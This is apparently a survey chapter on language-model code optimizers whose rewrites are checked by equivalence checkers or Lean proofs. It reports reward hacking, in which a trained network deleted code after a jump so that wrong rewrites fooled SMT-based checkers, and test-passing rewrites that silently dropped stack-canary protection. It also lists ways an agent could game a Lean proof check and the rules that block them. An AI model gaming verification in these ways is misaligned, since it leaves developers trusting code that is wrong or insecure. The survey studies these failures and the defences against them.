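Unlike random search, which starts afresh on each program, a neural network can apply what it has learned from many programs to new ones. Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, using 25,141 functions from open-source projects on GitHub. They first trained a small network to turn unoptimized assembly into GCC's -O3 assembly. In a second stage, called SILO, the network proposed its own versions. Whenever one passed the checks and had a lower estimated cost than GCC's, it replaced GCC's version in the training data.

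Each proposal had to pass tests and two checkers based on an SMT solver. The network made ten proposals for each function in a separate test set, and for 8.3% of the functions at least one passed these checks and beat GCC's code. Shypula and colleagues then inspected the successes by hand and found that nearly three in ten were wrong, which reduced the figure to 5.9%.

The network usually exploited the checkers by deleting code after a jump. One function checks whether a line of an email begins with a full stop followed by a line break, which marks the end of the message. The network removed the check for the line break, so the function always returned 0. Both checkers reported that the two versions were equivalent. When Shypula and colleagues also removed the jump, which did not change what the faulty version did, both checkers detected the error.

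The network had found this weakness through trial and reward, and it learned to apply the trick to other functions. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not learn the trick, but it improved only 0.9% of the functions, and fewer than one in 1,000 of its training samples beat GCC's code. The search method that found more real improvements also found more holes in the checkers.

The checkers also restricted which functions the network could work on. Shypula and colleagues had test cases for more than 100,000 functions, but only about a quarter passed their filters, which removed trivial functions and required the unoptimized and -O3 versions to agree. For functions with loops, the checkers covered at most four iterations and had 150 seconds to finish. The 5.9% counts functions with a lower estimated running time, based on typical instruction times, so it doesn't measure how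 much faster the programs ran.

### SuperCoder: more speed with a weaker check

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, used tests instead of formal checking to handle longer programs with loops. They collected 8,072 programs from programming competitions, averaging 130 lines of assembly, and used 200 for evaluation. A language model received the C source and GCC's -O3 assembly and had to write faster assembly. If the result failed a test or ran more slowly than GCC's version, the system kept GCC's version and counted the speedup as 1.

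Among 23 untuned models, Claude Opus 4 achieved the largest mean speedup, 1.43, although its output passed all tests for only 51.5% of the programs. Wei and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reward was the measured speedup if the model's output passed every test, and zero otherwise.

| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Mean speedup over GCC -O3 | Approximate mean among passing programs |
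|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 61.4% | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| LLM Compiler 13B | 59.5% | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 | 1.48 |

The last column follows from the other two, because every failed program counts as 1. Claude Opus 4 sped up its passing programs more than SuperCoder did, but it failed so often that the two means are almost equal. SuperCoder's mean also has a margin of error of 0.12, so the experiment doesn't show which model was better. Drawing eight answers from SuperCoder for each program and keeping the fastest correct one raised its mean to 1.93.

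SuperCoder relied heavily on the compiler's -O3 assembly. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source, none of its output compiled. The other models they tested, including Claude models, also did much worse without the assembly. These results are for models from 2025, but they show that SuperCoder had learned to edit good assembly rather than to write it from C source alone.

Some edits were real discoveries. In one program, Claude Opus 4 used a single processor instruction in place of a loop that counts the 1 bits in a 64-bit number. This is correct for every input, but the loop can run 64 times, so checkers limited to four iterations could not have confirmed it, and requiring such a check would have lost the speedup.

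Other edits gained speed by removing protection. Compilers often add code that places a secret value, called a stack canary, next to a function's local data and checks it before the function returns. If the value has changed because an attacker overwrote the data, the program stops. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4's best answers out of eight, about a quarter of the transformed programs that passed the tests had lost this protection. Ordinary tests don't attack the program, so they can't detect the loss.

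Each evaluation program had about nine tests, which together covered 96.2% of the lines of code and 87.3% of the branches. The 95.0% is a pass rate on these tests, and the share of programs that were actually correct may be lower. Wei and colleagues used tests because existing checkers for assembly could not handle the loops and branches in their programs. Because SuperCoder's code was tested but not proved correct, its 1.46 is not comparable with CryptOpt's 1.74, which applies to proved code.

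### Choosing among a compiler's own passes

A model can also let the compiler transform the code and decide only which passes to run and in what order. If the passes are correct, a bad decision can only make the program slower or larger. According to Wei and colleagues, most learned systems of this kind aim to reduce instruction count or code size and do not measure running time directly.

Kuepper and colleagues also tested a related technique, profile-guided optimization, on their cryptographic routines. It records what a program does when it runs, and the compiler uses that record to guide its decisions. It made GCC's code about 2% faster on average and about 15% faster for SIKEp434, but had a negligible effect on Clang's code. CryptOpt's code for the same routines was still much faster. However, profiles mainly help a compiler decide how to treat branches and function calls, and these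 routines have no branches, so the results probably understate what better decisions can gain in other code.

Wang and colleagues' changes to CompCert's inlining rules brought similarly small gains. In both cases, the larger speedups required transformations that the existing passes could not perform.

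## Experiments with language models and automatic equivalence checkers

Because Alive2 needs only the original and rewritten versions of a function, researchers can use it to check a language model's rewrites without building a new checker or asking the model for proofs. It also reports whether it refuted a rewrite or could not reach a verdict, which helps researchers distinguish the model's failures from the checker's.

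### Vectorizing loops

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite the 149 loops of TSVC, a standard test suite for vectorizing compilers, to process eight array elements at a time. One loop multiplies a[i] by c[i] and then adds a[i + 1] × d[i] to b[i]. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler did not vectorize this loop because it writes to a[i] and reads a[i + 1]. But each iteration needs the old value of a[i + 1], so a program can safely read eight of those values before it writes anything. GPT-4's version did this and ran 8.08 times as fast as GCC's code, 7.35 times as fast as Clang's and 2.09 times as fast as Intel's.

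Every candidate first had to match the original's output on random arrays. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a passing candidate for 125 of the 149 loops. These went to Alive2, and the ones it could not decide went through two further techniques:

| Stage | Proved correct | Found wrong | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on random arrays | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 in its standard form | 26 | 17 | 82 |
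| Original loop unrolled in C | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One array position at a time | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 57 | 61 | 31 |

Alive2 has to compare one iteration of the new loop with eight copies of the old loop body. Each copy normally includes a test for whether the loop ends there. Taneja and colleagues assumed that the number of iterations is a multiple of eight, which let them write out the eight copies in C without those tests. The resulting formulas were much easier to solve. The last technique applies only to loops in which no iteration depends on another, and five of the remaining 36 qualified.

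The 57 proved loops are 38.2% of the test suite. Alive2 in its standard form proved only 26 and could not decide at least 31 other correct ones, so a system relying on that form would have rejected more correct rewrites than it accepted. Testing alone would have accepted wrong rewrites, since 37 of the 125 candidates that passed the tests were wrong. In one of these wrong candidates, the original loop used an array only when a condition held, while the new code used eight of the array's elements every time. That can trigger undefined behaviour, which random tests may not reveal.

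The proofs cover a single iteration of the vector loop and assume that no elements are left over and that the arrays don't overlap. To apply these rewrites in general, a compiler would need to add a test for overlap and an ordinary loop for the leftover elements. On the 57 loops, the speedups over the compilers ranged from 1.1 to 9.4, but some loops ran slower than a compiler's version. The gains were large on a loop with complicated jumps and on several loops where compilers could not rule out a dependence between iterations. On simple loops, the compilers' vector code was often as good or better.

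*VecTrans* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite C source code until the compiler can vectorize it, and leaves the vector instructions to the compiler. For example, a loop that sets every a[i] to a[m] + b[i], where m is the middle position, changes a[m] itself halfway through. The model splits the loop at that point, so that a[m] stays constant within each part. Each rewrite must pass tests and then a check by Alive2, which compares it with the original before vectorization, while the two are still similar. After 20 unsuccessful rounds, the system keeps the original code.

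Zheng and colleagues tried this on 50 TSVC loops that compilers could not vectorize and one function from the graphics library Skia. It worked for 24 of the 51, at an average cost of $0.012 per function. On average, the rewritten functions ran 1.77 times as fast as the originals compiled at -O3 with Huawei's BiSheng compiler, and 1.20 times as fast as those compiled with Intel's. If the other 27 functions are counted as unchanged, the BiSheng average falls to about 1.31.

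Most of the failures came from the proposer. In 15 cases, the model concluded that vectorizing would not help, and in two it wrongly decided that the code was already optimized. Nine functions reached the limit of 20 rounds, possibly in part because of undecided checks. The last failure was an incorrect rewrite that both the tests and Alive2 accepted.

### A small model trained on Alive2's verdicts

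In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues used the checker both during and after training. Their task was peephole optimization, which replaces short instruction sequences with more efficient ones. In LLVM, a pass called InstCombine makes most of these replacements using thousands of hand-written rules. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, on 34,190 functions, each paired with InstCombine's optimized version.

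The main reward gave one point for an answer in the right format, a second if Alive2 proved the rewrite correct, and a third if the rewrite also matched InstCombine's exactly. It added up to one more point for textual similarity to InstCombine's rewrite, so that the model received some guidance even from failures. In the last stage of training, Fang and colleagues dropped the comparison with InstCombine and rewarded only a lower estimated running time, and only if Alive2 accepted the rewrite.

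They then tested the model on 4,386 other functions from the LLVM and GCC test suites:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed and proved correct | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Unchanged copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Valid code with a different meaning | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided by Alive2 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs passed, but most of these were copies of the input, which pass any equivalence check. After training, nearly 90% passed, and few of them were copies. The share of outputs that Alive2 could not decide was the same before and after training, although the trained model changed far more code.

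When a rewrite failed the check, the system kept the unoptimized -O0 version. The model's estimated speedup over -O0 averaged 2.30, compared with 2.39 for InstCombine. The model's version was better than InstCombine's for 20.1% of functions, worse for 22.6% and equal for the rest. Keeping the better of the two for each function gave a 17% improvement over InstCombine alone. One function stores two adjacent zeros in memory and reads them back as a single number. InstCombine kept the memory operations, while the model's version just returns 0.

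Fang and colleagues estimated these speedups by adding up the values that LLVM's cost model assigns to a function's instructions on an ARM processor. They did not time the programs. The sum counts each instruction once, even if it is in a loop that runs a million times, and does not account for the processor's ability to execute several instructions at once. It is a reasonable way to rank two versions that differ by small local changes, but reducing the sum by a factor of 2.30 does not mean that a program would run 2.30 times as fast.

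A rough calculation from the outcome table shows how much each kind of failure reduced the average speedup. About 10% of the functions fell back to -O0, so the average speedup among the others must have been about 2.5. If the undecided rewrites had all been correct and matched that average, the overall speedup would have risen from 2.30 to about 2.33. If the wrong and invalid rewrites had done so instead, it would have reached about 2.49. On this test set, the proposer's failures therefore reduced the speedup several times as much as the checker's did.

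The test set favours the checker, however, because Fang and colleagues kept only fairly short functions for which Alive2 could prove InstCombine's own version correct. By contrast, in Lopes and colleagues' study of complete programs at -O3, more than half of the changed functions used features that Alive2 did not support.

### Finding rules for compiler developers

A model can also look for optimizations that developers then add to the compiler by hand, as they did with Souper's suggestions. In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut optimized LLVM IR into short instruction sequences and asked a model to improve each one. LLVM's optimizer checks the syntax of the answer and tidies it up. A quick filter then discards answers that show no sign of improvement, and Alive2 checks the rest. If the syntax check or Alive2 finds an error, the model gets the error message and one more attempt.

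One of the discoveries simplifies code that takes the maximum of a number and 1, doubles the result, and then takes the maximum of that and 16. The first step is unnecessary because any number below 8 ends up as 16 anyway. Souper missed this optimization because it did not support the instruction for taking a maximum. Minotaur also missed it, although it supported the instruction.

For a controlled comparison, Xu and colleagues collected 25 missed optimizations that people had reported to LLVM after the models' training data ended. They ran six models five times each. Across all runs, the models together found 22 of the 25, compared with 15 for Souper and three for Minotaur. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, found 21 at least once but averaged 15.6 per run, about the same as Souper's total across all its settings. Still, the models found up to seven of the ten that Souper missed,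 mostly because those sequences contained instructions that Souper could not handle.

Over eleven months of development and occasional runs, Xu and colleagues reported 62 new missed optimizations. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 and fixed another 13. Four were duplicates, and three will stay unfixed because the change was too specialized, interfered with better optimizations or belonged in a later stage of the compiler. One fix changed the code of more than 3,000 files in 93 projects. But none of the fixes they timed on the SPEC CPU2017 integer benchmarks made a significant difference, and neither did a year of LLVM development, so such small changes may have little speed left to add on these programs.

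A discovery usually covers one particular case, and developers have to turn it into a general rule. For example, the bitwise expression ((x xor 173) and 94) xor 57 can be shortened to (x and 94) xor 53. The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with any constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, and 53 with (C₁ and C₂) xor C₃. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model generalizes such cases in four steps. It replaces constants with symbols, replaces fixed subexpressions with variables, removes unnecessary conditions, and extends the rule to other number widths. Alive2 checks the results, and a further check confirms that they save time.

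This system, LPG, generalized 90 of 102 optimizations. Hydra, an earlier tool that searches systematically for general rules, handles only integers. Of the 81 integer cases, LPG generalized 74 and Hydra 35. LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in two. Generality also matters for the checker, because a general rule needs only one check.

*Iago*, a talk by Mukherjee and Regehr at an LLVM developers' meeting in October 2025, described a model that takes over the search in a superoptimizer. On LLVM's test suite, Iago found 7.4% fewer improvements than Souper, but 35.7% of its improvements were ones Souper had not found. Iago therefore missed about 40% of what Souper found, while the two together found about a third more than Souper alone. Both tools produce checked results, so developers can combine them.

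Iago also produced correct answers that were useless. In one example, the program tested whether every 1 bit in x was also a 1 in y, although the surrounding code had already established that x equals y. The model replaced this with the test x = y. Both tests are always true there, so the replacement is correct and Alive2 cannot reject it, but the best answer was the constant "true".

### A model slower than the optimizer it imitated

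Singh and colleagues studied lazification, which delays computing a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function often ignores the argument, but otherwise wastes time on bookkeeping. They trained a version of Code Llama on 2,307 functions processed by Wyvern, a hand-written lazification optimizer, and tested it on programs from LLVM's test suite.

The programs took 0.218 seconds on average with the model, 97% longer than the 0.110 seconds they took with Wyvern. The median was also 75% higher, so the slowdown was widespread, although Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to a subset of slow benchmarks. Only 9.8% of the programs ran faster with the model. For about three quarters of the programs, the model delayed fewer arguments than Wyvern did and the program ran slower.

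Singh and colleagues' own data are evidence against their claim that this caution "emerges from architectural coupling with verification". The model never saw Alive2's verdicts during training, so it cannot have learned from them to avoid risky rewrites. Alive2 checked only the code that the trained model proposed, and only 19 programs failed at first, including those that did not compile. Seventeen of them had only syntax errors, and the other two also had semantic errors. The model repaired all 19 within nine rounds, so the system never had to fall back.

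The repairs may have removed a few good rewrites, but 19 programs are too few to explain the result. Singh and colleagues' percentages imply at least about 90 benchmarks, and most of those ran slower without failing a check.

The training data are a better explanation. Wyvern had changed only 615 of the 2,307 functions, so in nearly three quarters of the examples the right answer was to change nothing. A model trained on these examples will tend to leave code alone when it is unsure. Singh and colleagues list bias from Wyvern's examples among the limitations. The model's code was also bulkier, with about 1.3 times as many instructions as Wyvern's in two groups of benchmarks and up to 3.8 times as many memory reads in one. Timing the same model's first proposals with Alive2 switched off would settle the question, but the study did not do this.

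Fang and colleagues' model, by contrast, did receive Alive2's verdicts during training. Its reward discouraged copying, and it changed nearly every function. In places, though, it seems to have avoided risky changes. For a function whose result is always −159, InstCombine calculated the number in advance, while the model left a series of arithmetic instructions in the code. Fang and colleagues suspect that the reward discouraged the model from doing arithmetic, which it often got wrong. Training on a checker's verdicts can thus make a proposer attempt fewer risky changes, but the effect depends on what else the reward encourages.

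### Do counterexamples help?

Several systems pass Alive2's counterexamples back to the model. Xu and colleagues found that feedback helped with all six models. These are the average numbers of missed optimizations found per run, out of 25:

| Model | One attempt | With feedback and a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.8 | 7.4 |
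| o4-mini | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Mukherjee and Regehr reported the opposite. According to their slides, giving models counterexamples "does not work, at all", because the models did not seem to understand them. Simply telling the models to try again worked "sort of". The slides give no figures for either method.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the version with feedback also gets a second attempt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The feedback also includes syntax errors. In their worked example, the model wrote the maximum operation as an instruction, although LLVM provides it only as a function call. The error message identified the line, and the second attempt was correct. Mukherjee and Regehr also send syntax errors back to the model, and their objection concerns only counterexamples.

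However, a second attempt alone cannot explain the whole table. If it were independent of the first and equally likely to succeed, it could at most double the number of successes. That would give GPT-4.1 4.4, but the actual figure was 7.4, so the messages themselves must have helped that model. A second attempt might account for the smaller gains of the other five. The comparison does not show how much the counterexamples contributed.

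Other experiments suggest that the form of the feedback matters. In one of Taneja and colleagues' loops, a variable s grows by 2 in every iteration. GPT-4 first gave all eight positions of the vector the same value. After seeing the expected and actual output arrays, it correctly started them at 2, 4, 6, and so on up to 16. An output array shows such a pattern directly, whereas a solver's counterexample is often a single unusual input, chosen only because the rewrite fails on it.

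*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) examines a related task, finding facts that stay true throughout a loop. The model receives feedback on which step of its reasoning failed. With this feedback, it solved some problems that it had failed in all five initial runs, which is hard to explain by luck on another attempt.

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko et al., 2026) comes closest to holding the number of attempts constant. Its system, ACCLAIM, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to edit programs as C source, LLVM IR or assembly, and relies on tests instead of a formal checker. With four model calls per step, four successive rounds with feedback gave a mean speedup of 1.19 and 54.5% correct programs, while four independent attempts gave 1.11 and 42.1%. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of feedback,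 because each new round also starts from the best program so far.

Mukherjee and Regehr's own solution was to have the solver make the repair. They take a wrong answer from the model, keep its structure and replace parts such as constants with blanks. The solver then looks for values that make the rewrite correct on every input. Iago found more results, and more profitable ones, with this step than without it. The method suits cases where the model's answer has the right structure but a wrong number, because a solver can often quickly find the correct number, which a language model may find hard to calculate.

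Fang and colleagues used the feedback in training instead. They collected the model's failed attempts with Alive2's messages and trained the model to predict the message before correcting the code. Reinforcement learning without this step produced a model with 50.1% correct outputs, compared with 89.5% after the later stages. But those stages also showed the model InstCombine's correct answers and trained it for longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the messages alone.

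### What the checks cost

Traditional superoptimizers spend much of their time on useless candidates. According to *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026), a superoptimizer that tests candidates and then proves the survivors correct takes hours for each piece of loop-free code. Mukherjee and Regehr say that Souper needs about 24 hours on 128 processor cores to optimize SQLite. A language model proposes only a few candidates, so the checker answers far fewer queries.

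Xu and colleagues measured the difference on 5,000 instruction sequences, running each tool on a single thread and stopping Souper after 20 minutes per sequence:

| Tool | Average seconds per sequence | Sequences that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| LPO with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.7 | 0 |
| LPO with Llama 3.3 on local hardware | 26.2 | 0 |
| Souper, no new instructions | 2.8 | 0 |
| Souper, one new instruction | 37.2 | 80 |
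| Souper, two new instructions | 144.4 | 412 |
| Souper, three new instructions | 183.7 | 616 |

The Gemini run cost about $5.40, or a tenth of a cent per sequence. At that rate, processing the roughly 800,000 sequences that Xu and colleagues extracted from popular software would cost under $900 and take about two months on a single thread. That is affordable for a search whose results go into a compiler permanently, but nearly seven seconds per sequence would be far too slow for an ordinary build.

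Checking can be very fast. Singh and colleagues report an average of 2.46 milliseconds per check, so even nine rounds took only about 22 milliseconds, and model calls must have taken most of the time in that system. The slow queries are those that reach the time limit, as with Taneja and colleagues' loops. Most of the undecided cases there became solvable once the queries were rewritten without the extra exit tests, which probably helped more than a longer time limit would have.

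### How much the proposer and the checker each lost

On short code without difficult loops, the proposer caused most of the measured loss. Among Fang and colleagues' functions, wrong or invalid proposals outnumbered undecided ones by more than five to one. In Singh and colleagues' system, every program eventually passed the check, so nearly all the slowdown came from what the model proposed or left out.

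The checker's limits matter more for loops. Taneja and colleagues had no correct candidate for 61 loops, and the checker gave no verdict for another 31. Of the candidates that passed the tests and received a verdict, 61% were correct. If the same share of the undecided candidates were correct, the checker missed about 19 correct rewrites in addition to the 57 it accepted. The true number may be lower, since a complicated rewrite is both harder to check and more likely to be wrong. Alive2 in its standard form would have accepted 26 correct rewrites and missed at least 31.

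These counts leave out optimizations that never reach the checker. ACCLAIM's results give some idea of their value, because its tests can be run on any kind of change. On 100 programs from programming competitions, ACCLAIM achieved a mean speedup of 1.25 over Clang's -O3. A version limited to C source achieved 1.18, and a version limited to LLVM IR, which Alive2 can check, achieved only 1.04. Mikek and colleagues suggest using Alive2 to check the IR edits but note that comparing C source with assembly would need more powerful methods.

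Without one program, the mean speedup of 1.25 would be about 1.16. That program finds a path through a grid, and ACCLAIM made it 1,384 times as fast, partly by reserving memory for the whole grid in one step instead of row by row. Changes on this scale can involve several functions and loops of unknown length, which Alive2 was not built to compare. Nobody has proved that ACCLAIM's fast versions are correct, so the difference between 1.04 and 1.25 is at best a rough upper estimate of how much speedup would be lost on these programs by a restriction to IR.

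Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, some of them very small. Stronger models should make fewer of the mistakes that make up most of Fang and colleagues' table. But they won't reduce Alive2's timeouts or add support for the features it lacks, and they may propose larger changes that are harder to check. The checker will therefore probably account for a larger share of the loss, unless the proposer can supply proofs that make checking easier.

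## Experiments in which the model must also write the proof

A model that supplies a proof with each rewrite is no longer limited to changes that Alive2 can confirm. It can use a different algorithm if it can prove that the results agree.

Ye and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent receives a Lean function f and must return a faster function f′ with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x.

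### The acceptance rules

A Lean file can compile without proving what it seems to prove. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a service for checking Lean proofs, traces this to the freedom Lean gives its users, who can define new axioms, macros and proof commands. Ye and colleagues therefore insert the agent's submission into a fresh copy of the project and apply four rules:

1. All existing code must stay identical, byte for byte. Otherwise the agent could edit the old function until it matched the new one, for instance by making both return 0.
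2. The proof may rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise the agent could declare the equality it wants as a new axiom. This rule also excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.
3. The new function must be ordinary executable Lean code. Lean has annotations that make the compiler run other code, such as a C function, in place of a definition. With one of these, an agent could prove a slow definition correct and then run fast, wrong code.
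4. The proof kernel must check every step. Lean's native_decide command settles a claim by compiling and running a program, so a proof that used it would also depend on the compiler.

The checker also rejects definitions that would change what "equal" means for the types involved. After accepting a proof, it directs Lean's compiler to use f′ wherever the program calls f and confirms that the whole project still builds. The proof is about the functions as Lean's logic defines them, so the compiler and runtime remain part of the trusted computing base.

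*AXLE* allows the same three axioms. To run faster, it assumes that the kernel has checked everything already loaded into Lean, whereas slower tools recheck more. A file that inserts unchecked declarations directly could therefore get an invalid proof accepted.

### From exponential search to a table

One function in the study finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection of elements, in their original order, in which each is larger than the one before. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the length is 3, from the selection 2, 3, 4.

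The original function tries two options for each element. It takes the element, if it is larger than the last one taken, or skips it. Let H(L, p) be the best result for the list L when p was the last element taken. If L consists of an element x followed by a shorter list R, then:

- H(L, p) = max(1 + H(R, x), H(R, p)) if x is larger than p
- H(L, p) = H(R, p) otherwise

On an increasing list of 30 elements both options are always open, so the function explores 2³⁰ branches, about a billion.

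The agent's version fills in a table from the end of the list. Each entry holds an element and the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there, which is 1 plus the largest length among later entries with a larger element:

| Element | Later entries with a larger element | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 4 (length 1) | 2 |
| 5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5 (length 1), 3 (length 2), 4 (length 1) | 3 |

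The largest length in the table is the answer. For 30 elements, this takes fewer than 500 lookups.

The proof has to connect a search that remembers the last element taken with a table that has one entry per position. Let Q(L, p) be the largest length in L's table among entries whose element is larger than p, or 0 if there are none. The agent's lemma is that Q(L, p) = H(L, p) for every list L and p.

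The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For an empty list, both sides are 0. Otherwise L is again x followed by R, and the entry for x has length 1 + Q(R, x). If x is larger than p, then Q(L, p) is the larger of 1 + Q(R, x) and Q(R, p). By induction, the lemma holds for R, so H can replace Q in both places, which gives the formula for H(L, p). If x is not larger than p, x does not affect the value of either function.

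The lemma has to cover every p because this step uses the result for R twice, once with x as the last element taken and once with p. An induction that covered only the start of the search, when nothing has been taken, would fail at this step. The theorem about the whole function is the special case with no last element.

On the study's 261 test inputs, the running time fell from 1.42 seconds to 0.32 milliseconds, a 4,468-fold speedup. Alive2 could not have confirmed such a change for lists of every length.

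### Results on single functions

The example comes from Verina, a collection of 189 small Lean functions. Ye and colleagues' agent found faster versions with accepted proofs for 156 of them, including 21 that it found on a second attempt. With the other 33 counted as having a speedup of 1, the geometric mean speedup was 1.851, but the median was only 1.117.

A few very large gains account for much of the difference. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula. Without that function, the geometric mean would be about 1.74. Only 71 functions became more than 1.25 times as fast, and 38 more than twice as fast. The count of 156 includes any measured speedup above 1. The timing used nine paired trials in alternating order, but some of the smallest gains may still be noise.

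The agent often chose changes that made the proof easier:

- A square-root function counted upwards until the square was too large. The agent called a function from Lean's mathematical library instead, for which useful lemmas already existed, and the result was 21 times as fast.
- Another function built a sequence by appending to a list. The agent kept the same steps but used an array, for a speedup of 125. The proof only had to show that the array and the list always held the same elements.
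- A third function looks for an element that makes up more than half of a list. The new version stops as soon as one count passes half, which is 3.7 times as fast. This required a lemma that the counts of two different elements cannot add up to more than the length of the list.

These Verina functions were written for correctness rather than speed and mostly used lists, so they had more inefficiency to remove than production code usually has.

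### Results on whole applications

Few real applications exist in Lean. Ye and colleagues therefore built Aqueduct, a system in which agents port C, C++, Go and Rust programs to Lean. In 17 of the ported programs, the optimizing agent chose which functions to improve by reading the source code. It produced 92 rewrites with accepted proofs. The geometric means were:

| Comparison of speeds | 92 functions | 51 application scenarios |
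|---|---|---|
| Optimized Lean relative to ported Lean | 1.864 | 1.120 |
| Ported Lean relative to the original program | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Optimized Lean relative to the original program | about 0.23 | 0.148 |

All 92 functions became faster, and so did 47 of the 51 scenarios. The speedup falls from 1.864 to 1.120 because the rewritten functions take up only part of each program's running time. If each function ran 1.864 times as fast, together they would have to account for about 23% of the original running time to make the whole program 1.120 times as fast. The rest of the time includes reading and writing files, which the study left out.

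Many rewrites removed repeated work. For example, Cheat, a program originally written in Go, tidied up the same list of requested tags for every sheet it examined. The agent's version tidies the list once, which made the function 5.45 times as fast as the port and twice as fast as the Go original, both of which repeat the work. In all, 15 of the 92 optimized functions ran faster than their originals.

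A proof also makes it safe to add shortcuts for common inputs. In one program, a function that computes powers of ten entered its multiplication loop even for an exponent of zero. The agent made it return immediately in that case, for a 9.3x speedup.

### The price of moving to Lean

The optimized applications ran at 0.148 times the speed of the native originals, so they took almost seven times as long. Before optimization, the ports took about 7.6 times as long as the originals. Moving to Lean therefore slowed the applications far more than the proved rewrites sped them up. Some of the slowdown comes from Lean's runtime and some from inefficient code in the ports, but the measurements don't separate the two.

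Aqueduct checks its ports by testing, without a proof, and the ports also lost some of the original programs' behaviour. Across 40 ported programs, Ye and colleagues ran 18,642 hidden tests that the originals pass, and the ports passed 16,345, or 87.68%. A single agent working without Aqueduct's repeated testing and repair reached 68.17%. The port of the archiver 7zip, one of the largest programs, passed only 554 of 883 tests.

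The proofs show that each optimized function equals the function in the port, but not that the port equals the original program, so by Kirsch's rule the whole chain is only as trustworthy as the tests. The agents' own tests detected only 101 of the 190 faults that Ye and colleagues planted in the original programs.

### Lean proofs about code that LLVM compiles

A model can also write Lean proofs about code in another language, which avoids the slowdown. Liao and colleagues' system Trivet does this for LLVM IR. LLVM still compiles the program to native code, and Lean only checks the proof. Trivet takes the original code and a rewrite and tries to determine whether the rewrite is correct. It does not look for optimizations.

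Two attempts run in parallel, one to prove the rewrite correct and the other to refute it. In the first, an ordinary program writes the theorem, splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise, and proves the routine cases. GPT-5.5 then proves what remains, mainly that both versions return the same value and that the new one adds no undefined behaviour. In the second, the model suggests an input on which the rewrite might fail, and Trivet turns that input into a formal refutation. The acceptance rules resemble those of Ye and colleagues. The functions and the theorem must stay unchanged, and the proof may use only the standard axioms.

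On 148 cases from LLVM's development history, Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. The correct rewrites included the ten on which Alive2 timed out after two hours. Liao and colleagues had picked some cases because they were hard for Alive2, so the set doesn't show how often such timeouts occur in practice.

One rewrite replaces the unsigned-integer test (x / y) × y ≤ x with true. This is correct when y isn't zero, because division rounds down and multiplying back can't exceed x. On the 32-bit version, Alive2 ran for two hours without reaching a verdict, while Trivet took 339 seconds. Alive2's solver translates division and multiplication into circuits, which makes this simple argument hard to find. On 15 easier rewrites, Alive2 needed less than a second each and Trivet about eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet when Alive2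 times out.

Trivet can also prove some rewrites that remove a loop. In one example, the original divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The rewrite divides n by a × b. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original starts from 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 / 12 is also 8 when rounded down. The model proved that the two programs agree for any number of iterations by showing that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still possible never changes.

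In the case that Trivet failed to settle, the rewrite replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. This is wrong when n is 0 and x is poison, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. The model didn't find this input in five attempts. With a fallback, the loop would stay in place.

The score of 147 out of 148 applies to a narrow range of code. Trivet handles only integer operations, without memory or floating-point numbers, in code that has either no loop or one simple loop.

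Other projects also prove properties of code written in languages other than Lean. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), Microsoft's SymCrypt team uses Lean to verify the cryptographic library's Rust code as engineers write it, including versions tuned for particular processors. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that, over 1,595 sessions, agents proved 22 theorems in Rocq about existing C code from a decompression library. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in the C code.

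Assembly has been harder. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt by the blogger and several models to prove that optimized ARM assembly matched Lean functions, so that models could then tune the assembly freely. This worked only for tiny functions. An existing example, a short routine that counts the 1 bits in a number, needed more memory than the blogger's computer had.

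### Whole programs with proofs

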